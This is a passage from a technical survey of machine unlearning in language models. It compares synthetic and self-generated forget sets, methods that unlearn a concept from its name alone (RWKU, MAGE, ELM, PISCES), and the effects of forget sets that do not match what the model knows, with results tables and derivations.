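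CTFTime did badly in a different way, because general ability collapsed along with the targeted cybersecurity ability. A contest write-up is mostly code, commands and ordinary explanation, which may be why training against it harms other abilities so much. With the chance-prediction method, Mistral lost only 4.2% of its general ability, but its cybersecurity accuracy also fell only slightly, from 41.5% to 38.3%.

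Xu and colleagues later tested most of these sets on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which provides a partly independent check. The table shows accuracy after unlearning with RMU and with ELM, a method that trains the model to continue forget texts as a non-expert would. The last row is their own forget set, BiForget. Lower accuracy is better for biology and cybersecurity, and higher is better for MMLU.

| Forget set | Biology, RMU | Cybersecurity, RMU | MMLU, RMU | Biology, ELM | Cybersecurity, ELM | MMLU, ELM |
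|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| Expert | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 | 32.2 | 27.1 | 61.6 |
| Textbooks | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| Keyword | 70.4 | 38.2 | 62.1 | 65.5 | 46.3 | 59.3 |
| Filtered | 55.8 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 68.8 | 46.3 | 60.6 |
| BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.3 |

The keyword and filtered sets are as weak here as Zhu and colleagues found. With RMU, however, the textbooks removed far more biology knowledge than in the original experiments, and MMLU fell by nearly 19 points. Zhu and colleagues had kept MMLU at 59.7% but left biology at 49.2%, so the two teams probably ended up at different points on the same trade-off. The ELM results are harder to reconcile. For Llama 3 and biology, Zhu and colleagues ranked the textbooks above the expert papers, but here the expert papers do better by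 28 points. Xu and colleagues were testing a rival method, and baselines seldom get as much care as the method being proposed. Even so, the ranking is unreliable if it reverses between two teams using the same model and unlearning method.

### Textbooks about Harry Potter

Zhu and colleagues also wrote textbooks about the Harry Potter books and compared them with excerpts from the novels, using multiple-choice questions about the stories. With RMU on Llama 3, the textbooks worked clearly better. Accuracy on the questions fell from 75.6% to 26.2%, and general ability fell by only 2.4%. With the excerpts, accuracy on the questions fell to 36.8%, general ability fell by 33.9%, and accuracy on the maths problems fell from 75.3% to 20.6%.

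Much of a novel is plain narration, so disturbing the model's activations on every sentence may also disturb how it reads ordinary text. A textbook on the wizarding world names that world's characters and objects in almost every sentence. But with representation rerouting, the novels came close to the textbook (a utility of 29.4 against 33.4), so the textbook's advantage depends on the unlearning method.

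Several of the other Harry Potter figures need checking against a later version of the paper. For Mistral with representation rerouting and for Llama 3 with ELM, the textbook rows repeat the novels' story accuracy and general loss, yet the utility scores differ and can't follow from those numbers. For Mistral with RMU, the paper reports a general loss of 37.9% for the novels, but the three general accuracies beside it imply a loss of about 3%. If those accuracies are right, the novels would score about 30, close to the textbooks' 31.6.

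### Does variety help?

Zhu and colleagues gave the pipeline so many steps because they expected varied text to work better for unlearning. They tested this by removing the steps one after another. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how many runs of words the texts share, so a higher score means less variety. The utility figures are averages over two models and three unlearning methods.

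| Version of the pipeline | Biology: Self-BLEU | Biology: utility | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| Without points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| Without points or reader levels | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Chapters straight from the domain name | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

Each step made the text more varied in both domains. The full pipeline led to better unlearning in biology, but in cybersecurity the steps made no real difference to it. The full pipeline also did better on Harry Potter, with a utility of 28.1 compared with 21.7 for the shortest pipeline.

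The full pipeline's average gain in biology did not hold for every method. With RMU, the shortest pipeline scored higher than the full one on both models (26.8 against 22.4 on Mistral, 20.3 against 15.5 on Llama 3). The gain came from the other two methods, especially representation rerouting on Llama 3, where utility fell from 21.4 to 5.0 without the extra steps. RMU may need only a rough sample of the subject's vocabulary, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

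Variety is also not enough if the text covers the wrong part of biology. Xu and colleagues measured variety by meaning instead of shared wording, and the filtered biology set scored 0.34, the keyword set 0.18, the textbooks 0.15 and the expert papers 0.14. The two most varied sets removed the least biology.

### BiForget: the target model as writer

GPT-4o-mini wrote its textbooks without information about the model that would be unlearned, so it may have included facts that the target never learned and left out others that the target knows well. Xu and colleagues designed BiForget to avoid this by having the target model write its own forget set. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) had already used self-generated data for unlearning, partly because real forget data is often private, rare or legally restricted.

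To build a forget set for a whole domain, BiForget first asks the target model to list central concepts, facts, characters or events. It puts each one into question templates, such as a request to explain in two or three sentences why a given character matters to the Harry Potter story. It varies the randomness of the model's answers to get different wordings, and a classifier discards answers that fall outside the domain. A second stage uses adversarial prompts to draw out material that ordinary questions miss. The target model wrote all the forget data, though GPT-5 wrote the templates.

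The first stage stops by a rule. A separate model, SimCSE, turns each text $x_i$ into an embedding $\mathbf{h}(x_i)$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Xu and colleagues then take the average distance between all pairs of the $n$ texts so far:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\Omega)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf{h}(x_i),\mathbf{h}(x_j))\big).$$

They recompute it after every batch and stop when it changes by less than 0.001. For Harry Potter, this took about a thousand texts.

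The rule detects when the answers stop getting more varied on average, but they may still miss parts of the domain. Suppose the set holds 950 texts and the model then writes ten about a part of the story it hasn't mentioned before. About 2% of all pairs include any of those ten, so the average distance rises by 0.001 only if they lie about 0.05 further from the rest than the rest lie from each other. The procedure could therefore stop just as the model starts to cover new material.

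The procedure is simpler for a single fact. The target model rewrites the statement from another perspective or in another style, and the forget set contains the original and the rewrites. For TOFU's question-answer pairs, one round was usually enough because further versions added almost no new meaning.

### What the self-written sets achieved

BiForget did best of all the sets on biology in the table above, and with RMU it lowered the MMLU score by about one point. It used 9,196 chunks of 128 tokens, against 20,505 for the textbooks and 24,453 for the expert papers. On cybersecurity, the expert set led to more forgetting with both methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the target model, which answered only 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning and so may write poorly about the subject. This is a serious limitation for hazardous domains, because a model can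 know enough to pick the correct answer from four options without being able to write an accurate paragraph on the subject, and that knowledge still needs to be removed.

On Harry Potter, Xu and colleagues used the MUSE model that had trained on the books. Gradient ascent and NPO alone destroyed the model's usefulness whichever forget set they used. When they added a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set, the self-written data did the least damage:

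| Forget set, gradient ascent with retain penalty | Answers about the books | Answers on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Novels | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Textbooks | 15.3 | 9.2 |
| BiForget | 14.8 | 20.7 |

Better forget data did not fix this method. A score of 20.7 is better than 9.2 but still far below 74.5, and unlearning with each of the three sets reduced knowledge of the books to well below the reference.

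The rewritten facts helped a little on TOFU. On the two-author set, forget quality with NPO rose from 0.27 to 0.33, and model utility hardly changed. OBLIVIATE, a method from the same group, rose from 0.08 to 0.92, but that test has only 40 questions. With twenty authors, OBLIVIATE scored 0.81 on the original pairs and 0.82 with the rewritten ones. On the larger sets, no other method got above 0.14 even with the extra data. Adding reworded facts to a forget set seems to take little effort and help modestly.

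### Does an outside writer know what the target knows?

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for self-written data. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the real forget texts, which nobody has, and $q$ the distribution of the synthetic ones. Let $g_f$ and $g(q)$ be the average changes to the weights that each would call for. If similar texts call for similar changes, with $L$ limiting how fast the change can vary from text to text, then

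$$\lVert g(q)-g_f\rVert\leq L\,W_1(q,p_f),$$

where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least average distance by which one would have to move the texts of one distribution to turn it into the other. They then argue that the target model's writing lies closer to $p_f$ than another model's does, since the target trained on the real texts, and conclude that its writing gives the better update.

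This conclusion doesn't follow. The inequality gives an upper bound on the error, and a smaller bound for one writer doesn't mean a smaller error. The closeness premise is also an assumption, and a model's answer to a question can differ a lot from the newspaper or novel it learned from. They add that the comparison with the real forget texts assumes that what to forget and what to keep are clearly separate in meaning, which is hardly the case in a field such as biology.

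Xu and colleagues had three models write Harry Potter sets with the BiForget procedure. They scored relevance by how close the texts lay to the phrase "Harry Potter" on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, with lower scores being better. The target model scored 14.9, Llama-3-8B 18.0 and Qwen2.5-14B 19.7. The textbooks had scored 48.1, so most of the improvement came with the procedure, and the gaps between the three models aren't much larger than the variation of 2.8 between random seeds. The measure is also odd, because the novels themselves scored 36.4, worse than all three generated sets. It favours prose that keeps mentioning Harry Potter by name. Xu and colleagues report no unlearning results for these three sets.

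Zhu and colleagues ran that experiment with their textbook prompts and representation rerouting. They had Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini each write a biosecurity set, then used each set for unlearning in Mistral and Llama 3. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy after unlearning, with the change in general ability in brackets.

| Writer of the textbooks | Mistral unlearns | Llama 3 unlearns |
|---|---|---|
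| None (original model) | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% (−9.9%) | 37.7% (−4.1%) |
| Mistral | 27.2% (−1.7%) | 44.7% (−0.9%) |
| Llama 3 | 49.4% (−1.4%) | 53.1% (+0.1%) |

Mistral did best with its own text, which fits the argument that a model should write its own forget set. But Llama 3's text was the worst for both Mistral and Llama 3 itself. How well each model writes about biosecurity seems to explain these results better than whether the writer matched the target. For Harry Potter, the writer made hardly any difference, and every combination of writer and target ended between 24% and 27%. Perhaps any model trained on web text can write adequately about a famous series, but few can write well about biosecurity.

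*Confess What You Know* (2026), which studies facts about particular people and things, traces unlearning failures to the mismatch that worries Xu and colleagues, between the forget set and the model's memory. An outside writer is most likely to miss what the target model remembers when that knowledge is rare, such as the contents of one town's newspaper. For a broad domain such as biosecurity, the quality of the writing matters more, and a stronger outside model may write a better forget set. Nobody has yet run the full BiForget procedure with several writers and compared the unlearned models.

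## Can a model forget a concept when given only its name?

Someone who wants a model to forget her can give the company her name, but she can't see what the model has learned about her. Sending the company her private texts would expose them again, as Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU*. They add that one fact may come from many training documents, so finding every source is very hard. The company also has reason to prefer receiving only a name. *From Anchors to Supervision* warns that a forget set supplied by a stranger is hard to check, since it may contain other people's data or text designed to damage the model.

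Some methods that start from a name have the model write out what it knows about the concept, then use that text as the forget set. Others use no forget texts and instead change the instructions, the activations or the weights. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny lists removing a whole concept, rather than a given forget set, among the field's open challenges.

### RWKU: famous people and no forget set

The RWKU benchmark gives an unlearning method the original model and the name of a famous person, usually with a short description, but no forget or retain texts. Its 200 targets are the people from a list of famous people whose Wikipedia pages get the most views, so most models have already learned a lot about them.

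Jin and colleagues build substitute forget data in several ways:

- The model writes descriptions of the person, which serve as forget texts for gradient ascent and NPO.
- The model also writes deliberately false descriptions. DPO then trains it to prefer these to the ordinary ones.
- For refusal training, the model writes questions about the person.
- For comparison, they also run gradient ascent on text from the person's Wikipedia page.

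Two other methods use no forget texts. One just instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. The other, representation engineering, compares the model's activations after expert keywords and after novice keywords, and uses the difference to steer its activations while it answers.

The tests include fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, such as role-play and questions in French. The researchers used GPT-4 to write them from Wikipedia and kept only those that Llama 3 8B could answer. Neighbour questions test related knowledge outside the target. A model that has unlearned Stephen King shouldn't be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

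The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers removed one at a time. The scores measure overlap with the right answer.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction only | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Representation engineering | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
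| Gradient ascent, model's own text | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 40.7 | 36.5 | 43.7 | 68.1 |
| NPO, model's own text | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| DPO, false descriptions | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

The model's own text led to about as much forgetting as Wikipedia text and did less damage to neighbours. On Phi-3, a smaller model, it led to much more forgetting. The overall score on the target fell from 51.8 to 21.6, compared with 42.2 with Wikipedia text. Jin and colleagues suggest that much of a Wikipedia page has little to do with the person, while the model's own text is closer to what it remembers.

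The instruction worked best on Llama 3, but on Phi-3 the overall score only fell to 36.0. The instruction also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can remove it gets the knowledge back. As a side effect, DPO lowered Llama 3's score on general trivia from 53.5 to 25.8, probably because training it to invent facts about one person made it more likely to invent other facts. Removing many people at once was harder, and gradient ascent began to severely damage the model at 30 people.

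### Asking the model more than once

Asking a model only once to describe a target may bring out just the best-known facts. MAGE, the method in *From Anchors to Supervision*, prompts the model about the target ten times and records the people, works and events that come up. On RWKU, it keeps those that appear in at least a fifth of the answers, prompts the model about each in connection with the target, and repeats the process once. It then turns the links into questions whose answer is the target, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. There is also a neighbour set of questions whose answers are other people, such as Ed Sheeran.

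The RWKU results for MAGE cover only eight people, with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Unlearning with NPO on MAGE's questions cut the overall score on the targets from 67.8 to 33.0. The final score was 36.9 with questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia and 68.4 with the simpler elicitation procedure that Ma and colleagues used. However, the MAGE run also cut the neighbour score from 69.0 to 40.4 and the general trivia score from 40.6 to 16.6, so much of the forgetting wasn't specific to the target. Gradient ascent that also used the neighbour set left the neighbour score at 58.4 but only cut the target score to 48.6.

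Errors in the generated questions hardly changed the results of gradient ascent, even as the share of incorrect items varied from 0% to 100%. This may be because MAGE computes the forget loss only on the answer, which is the target's name, so a question with a wrong date still trains the model not to produce that name.

MAGE's results on TOFU are weaker. With NPO on the two-author set, forget quality was 0.17 using TOFU's own pairs and 0.10 using MAGE's. The procedure also found much less to ask about, with about 14 rounds of prompting per target on TOFU compared with about 88 per famous person on RWKU. Ines Varga is closer to the TOFU targets, since a model may know only two or three things about her.

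### Concept Unlearning: a name and its facts

RWKU doesn't formally define what belongs to a person. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, by Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), defines a concept as an entity together with the facts that contain it. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). If $e$ is the entity to forget, the concept is the set

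$$U=\{(s,r,o): s=e \ \text{or}\ o=e\}.$$

One can picture the model's knowledge as a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. The concept is then one node with all its edges.

The formal requirement is that the model should never add a fact from $U$ to a conversation. Let $g$ be a procedure that extracts triplets from text, $M(x)$ the model's reply to a prompt $x$, and $x\Vert M(x)$ the two joined together. For every prompt $x$ and every fact $u$ in $U$,

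$$u\notin g(x)\;\Rightarrow\; u\notin g\big(x\,\Vert\,M(x)\big).$$

If a user asks "Who defeated Voldemort?" and the model replies "Harry Potter", the model has failed, because the question and reply together state a fact even though the reply alone does not. The model is allowed to repeat a fact that the user has already stated.

Nobody can test every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues use two narrower requirements. Node unlearning means the model doesn't name the entity when given facts about it, as in the question about Voldemort. Edge unlearning means the model doesn't supply the facts when given the entity's name, as in "Where did Harry Potter study?"

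This definition covers only the character, but many people mean more than that by "forget Harry Potter". The fact that Hogwarts has four houses doesn't mention him, so it is outside $U$, though a publisher who wanted the whole series removed would probably include it.

### Eliciting the facts again at every step

The method has a separate loss for facts and for descriptions, and alternates between them. To obtain facts, it asks the current model to write triplets about Harry Potter. The original model checks them, and the method discards any that it rejects. Each remaining triplet becomes a sentence in two parts, such as $X_{\text{ent}}=$ "Harry Potter" and $X_{\text{attr}}=$ "defeated Voldemort". With gradient ascent, the method minimises

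$$\mathcal{L}_1=\log\pi_\theta(X_{\text{attr}}\mid X_{\text{ent}}),$$

which makes the fact less probable after the name without penalising the name itself.

For the descriptions, the method asks the original model to "Tell me about Harry Potter" and minimises the probability of the whole text:

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\log\pi_\theta(X_{\text{sent}}).$$

Both losses also have an NPO version.

The method elicits the descriptions once and keeps them fixed for stability, but it elicits the facts again at every iteration because the model's answers change as it forgets. A model forgetting Harry Potter may at first mention Voldemort and Hogwarts. Once those facts become improbable, the same request may bring out Harry's scar or owl, which a fixed list might have missed. The original model has to do the checking because the current one becomes less reliable with each step.

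Yamashita and colleagues tested unlearning on 30 real people from WIKI-FACT, a dataset they built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and 20 invented authors from TOFU. NodeAcc measures how often the model correctly fills in a person's masked name in a text, and EdgeAcc measures how often it correctly completes a fact about the person. Both metrics count only items the model got right before unlearning, so every score starts at 100%. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. The gradient ascent and NPO baselines were trained on the datasets' own texts.

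| Dataset | Method | Target NodeAcc | Target EdgeAcc | Others' NodeAcc | Others' EdgeAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI-FACT | Instruction only | 22.6 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 84.4 |
| WIKI-FACT | Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| WIKI-FACT | NPO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 31.4 |
| WIKI-FACT | Concept Unlearning, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| WIKI-FACT | Concept Unlearning, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 84.5 |
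| TOFU | Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 67.9 |
| TOFU | NPO | 0.0 | 5.4 | 38.9 | 61.3 |
| TOFU | Concept Unlearning, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 69.4 |
| TOFU | Concept Unlearning, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 |

The method's main advantage on WIKI-FACT is that it does less damage to the model's knowledge of other people. The model still lost about 30% of its ability to name them, and Llama 3.1 8B lost about half.

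A model that had never heard of a person would still guess some citizenships and occupations correctly, so the scores of exactly zero suggest that the model is avoiding the right answers. Yamashita and colleagues also report the best number of training passes for each person, which a developer couldn't choose without their tests.

With the fact loss alone, Mistral still named the target 80.1% of the time, and EdgeAcc was 23.9%. With the description loss alone, both fell to zero, but the scores for other people dropped to 17.0% and 33.1%. The fact loss seems to reduce how much forgetting the more destructive description loss has to produce.

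Elicitation drew out only 38.0% of the facts that Mistral knew about the target. Prompting it separately for each kind of relation, such as birthplace or occupation, raised this to 88.0%. Forgetting was already complete before this change, but the better coverage raised the scores for other people to 74.2% and 89.1%. Coverage therefore affected how much other knowledge the model lost, whereas for Ma and colleagues it mostly affected how much the model forgot about the target.

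### ELM: the model as its own classifier

ELM, which Zhu, Xu and their colleagues used to compare forget sets, changes what the model learns from a forget text. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a language model can classify text without being prompted to. If a passage is more probable after "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" than after "This text is written by a novice with no knowledge of bioweapons", the model in effect classifies it as a specialist's work. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of those two probabilities is proportional to the ratio of the two labels' probabilities given the passage.

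ELM uses this rating to set a new target for each next token $x_t$, given the tokens before it, $x_{<t}$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the original model, $c_-$ is the expert prefix, $c_+$ is the novice prefix, and $\eta$ is the strength. Suppose "His best friends are" can continue only with "Ron" or "kind", and the model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.6. The expert prefix raises this to 0.8, and the novice prefix lowers it to 0.2. At $\eta=1$, "Ron" gets a weight of $0.6\times0.2/0.8=0.15$ and "kind" gets $0.4\times0.8/0.2=1.6$, so after normalizing, the new probability of "Ron" is about 0.09. Words that an expert and a novice would use equally often keep their relative weights.

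ELM trains small add-on matrices in the model's early layers so that the model's predictions match these new probabilities. A retain loss keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's, and an optional fluency loss keeps smaller models from writing gibberish about the erased subject.

The method needs texts about the concept, though not replacement answers. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 samples from WMDP's biology forget corpus, 1,000 from its cybersecurity corpus and 3,000 extracts from the Harry Potter novels, each up to 700 characters long. They also needed a retain set. Without it, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, which is roughly chance.

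With all three losses, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 29.7% on WMDP biology and to 56.6% on MMLU. When the researchers replaced the expert-and-novice signal with random targets, biology accuracy fell only to 57.9%, but cybersecurity accuracy still fell from 44.3% to 28.7%. The model's own rating therefore mattered much more for biology than for cybersecurity. Llama 3 70B, which is closer in size to the chatbots people use, fell from 82.4% to 32.1% on biology without the fluency loss term.

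ELM reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on four-option questions about Harry Potter from 66.4% to 38.3%, compared with 58.6% for the model from "Who's Harry Potter?". ELM also reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

### Editing the weights directly

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that removes a concept without training on any text about it. PISCES edits the model's MLP layers, which earlier research links to stored facts. Each layer adds together many fixed vectors, in amounts that depend on the input. One vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting it would damage unrelated knowledge.

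PISCES separates the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, an additional model that breaks a vector down into many more features, most of them close to zero. It works in four steps:

1. For each feature, PISCES finds the words that the feature makes most or least probable. Features whose words are mostly about Harry Potter become candidates.
2. A person looks through the candidates and removes unsuitable ones.
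3. PISCES finds the MLP vectors in which a chosen feature is strong, meaning at least a set fraction of its highest value in any vector.
4. It changes the feature's value in those vectors to a negative number, converts them back and puts them into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, and asked 50 open-ended questions about each. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. In a relearning test, they trained the model, after erasure, on text about the concept that didn't contain the answers, to see whether the knowledge came back. The scores are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

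| Method | Gemma 2 2B: concept | Gemma: similar subjects | Gemma: concept after relearning | Llama 3.1 8B: concept | Llama: similar subjects | Llama: concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

PISCES erased hardly more than the best alternative on either model. Its clearest advantage is its resistance to relearning, although accuracy on the concept still recovered to 51.5% of the original level on Gemma and 65.4% on Llama. The comparison may understate what ELM and RMU can do, because each had only the concept's Wikipedia article as forget text, far less than ELM had in its original experiments.

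The method also depends on how well the autoencoder has separated the concept. This method worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball, which had clear features, and worse on uranium. A private person such as Ines Varga would be much harder, because an autoencoder is unlikely to have a feature for that person.

### How much data does a "data-free" method use?

Researchers describe these settings as "zero-shot", "corpus-free" or "data-blind". Each term means at least that the method doesn't need the original training corpus, but the methods differ considerably in what they do need.

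| Method | How it identifies the concept | Text to forget | Text to keep | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or NPO in RWKU | A name, usually with a description | The model's own descriptions | None | None |
| MAGE | A name or short description | Questions from the model's own answers | Generated neighbour questions and general text, both optional | A way to extract names from answers |
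| Concept Unlearning | A name | The model's own facts and descriptions | None | The original model as a checker; optionally a list of relations |
| ELM | Expert and novice prefixes | Real documents | Unrelated text | The original model's predictions |
| PISCES | Words related to the concept | None | None | Autoencoders for the MLP layers, manual filtering, questions for choosing settings |
| Instruction only | A name | None | None | The instruction must stay in the prompt |

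Only PISCES and the instruction avoid forget texts, and PISCES shifts much of the data requirement to training its autoencoders, which takes a lot of text and computation. The autoencoders can be reused, so each further concept takes little extra text or computation.

Some methods also use a stronger model. Zhu and colleagues need a capable model to write their textbooks, and *Confess What You Know* calls its method data-blind but uses GPT-4o to organise what the target model reveals. This hardly matters for a famous person. But if the target model reveals Ines Varga's illness, sending its answer to another company's model would disclose it again, a disclosure that asking for only a name should prevent.

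Every method also needs a way to decide when to stop. For Stephen King, researchers can write tests from Wikipedia. For a private person, the company would have to ask her for the facts or test only what the model has already revealed, and the second option would miss anything the model knows but hasn't revealed.

### Know-how doesn't fit into facts

Yamashita and colleagues say that their definition covers only knowledge in triplet form, and leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work. Baking sourdough is a harmless example of procedural knowledge. A recipe contains facts that fit in triplets, such as (sourdough, contains, flour), but a baker also has to know the order of the steps, how long to wait and what to change if the dough is too wet. Much of this applies to other breads and can be explained without the word "sourdough". A model could lose every triplet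 that contains the word and still guide someone who describes the loaf without naming it.

It is also harder to decide exactly what the model should forget. Deleting a person's birthplace needn't affect much else, but a procedure consists of steps that people also use for harmless purposes. *ConceptGuard* (2026) studies such dual-use concepts, where the model should lose the harmful use and keep the benign one. The concept's name can't distinguish these uses because it is the same for both.

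## What happens when the forget set does not match what the model knows?

Nobody can look inside a model to check a forget set against what the model has learned. Suppose Ines Varga's letter lists her address, her illness and her daughter's school. The model learned the address and the illness from a newspaper article. It also learned her doctor's name, which she left out of the letter because she had forgotten that the article mentioned it. The training data contained nothing about the school, so her list also includes something the model never learned.

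*Confess What You Know* studies both errors, calling it "under unlearning" to leave out known facts and "out-of-knowledge unlearning" to ask to remove facts the model never learned. These errors tend not to show up in the usual benchmarks. TOFU's forget set contains exactly the facts that researchers taught the model. *Opt-Out* (2024) introduces a dataset about 20 real entities and draws on popular Wikipedia pages, because it is hard to judge forgetting if the model knew little beforehand. That makes sense for a test, but people who ask for removal are often obscure.

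### What one training step does to other facts

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)$ be the average loss on a set $\mathcal{D}$ of questions and answers, and let $g_{\mathcal{D}}$ be its gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest. One step of gradient ascent on the forget set $F$ moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the forget set's gradient:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,g_F.$$

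For a small step, the loss on any other set $\mathcal{D}$ changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights. Hence

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(\mathcal{D})=\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta')-\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_{\mathcal{D}}\rangle.$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the forget set's gradient is $(2,0)$. The loss on a set with gradient $(1,1)$ rises by $2\eta$, because that set also depends on the first weight. The loss on a set with gradient $(0,3)$ doesn't change, because that set depends only on the second weight. Unlearning therefore damages other sets that share weights with the forget set in this way, even if the facts are unrelated.

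The paper builds two measures on this formula. Write $L+$ for the facts that the model knows and the request includes, $L-$ for those that it knows and the request omits, and $R$ for facts about other people. The forget set is $L+$. The targeted forgetting effect is

$$E_{\text{tf}}=\Delta\mathcal{L}(L+)-\Delta\mathcal{L}(R)\approx\eta\big(\lVert g_{L+}\rVert^2-\langle g_{L+},g_R\rangle\big),$$

and the entity generalisation effect is

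$$E_{\text{eg}}=\Delta\mathcal{L}(L-)-\Delta\mathcal{L}(R)\approx\eta\big(\langle g_{L+},g_{L-}\rangle-\langle g_{L+},g_R\rangle\big).$$

Both subtract the damage to the model's knowledge of other people. Without that subtraction, a model that was getting worse at everything would appear to be forgetting the omitted facts. If $E_{\text{eg}}$ is near zero, the model is forgetting the omitted facts no faster than facts about other people.

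Now add a set $N+$ of facts that the request includes but the model never learned. If $N+$ is as large as $L+$, the gradient of the combined forget set is the average of the two, and other people's facts suffer from both halves:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(R)\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{L+},g_R\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{N+},g_R\rangle.$$

The second term produces no forgetting. The formula covers a single small step, so the researchers recalculated the gradients throughout training and measured the results directly.

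### A controlled mismatch

The experiment used 20 of TOFU's invented authors and 15 facts about each. The model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, learned ten of the 15, as well as every fact about the other 180 authors. The unlearning request covered five of the ten learned facts about each author and, in one version of the experiment, the five the model had never seen. Unlearning used plain gradient ascent with no retain loss. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the right answer.

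| Facts | Before unlearning | After 60 steps, only known facts requested | After 60 steps, unknown facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the request covered only known facts, the probabilities of the omitted facts fell about as much as those of facts about unrelated authors. One can estimate the two measures from the middle column by treating each probability as that of a single token, so that the loss is $-\ln p$. The loss rose by about 0.75 more on the requested facts than on the other authors' facts, but by only about 0.05 more on the omitted facts. The measured $E_{\text{tf}}$ likewise rose steeply while $E_{\text{eg}}$ stayed near zero. In Varga's case, the model would forget her address but still know her doctor's name.

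Adding unknown facts made the omitted facts much less probable, but it lowered the probability of facts about the other authors just as much. Testing only the omitted facts could therefore make the change look like progress. The requested facts ended up at nearly the same level in both versions, so the extra damage brought almost no benefit.

According to the paper, facts that the model doesn't know do so much harm because their gradient has no stored fact to weaken, so it overlaps with the gradients of everything else. The form of the loss may be another reason. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. For a well-learned token with $p=0.995$, that factor is 0.005. For an unfamiliar one with $p=0.2$, it is 0.8, or 160 times as much. The unknown facts could therefore supply most of the update at the start of unlearning. NPO doesn't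 avoid this at first, because it compares each answer's probability with the original model's, and the two start out equal for both known and unknown facts. SimNPO makes no such comparison and should have a smaller gradient on an improbable answer, but the paper doesn't test it.

The damage looks smaller when measured by the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones for the other authors, which ended at 0.640 without the unknown facts and 0.609 with them. The model had become much less confident but often still wrote similar answers. Gradient ascent without a retain loss is also the setting where one would expect the most collateral damage.

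### CONFS: eliciting facts and checking them

The paper's remedy is CONFS, short for "confession-to-forget-set", which builds the forget set from the target model's own answers. It starts from a name and works as follows:

1. Confession. The developer prompts the target model five times to recall everything it remembers about the person, without guessing.
2. Splitting. GPT-4o turns each claim into triplets of subject, relation and object, then breaks up any that contain several facts. "A B.S. in Economics from the Wharton School" becomes one fact about the school and another about the degree.
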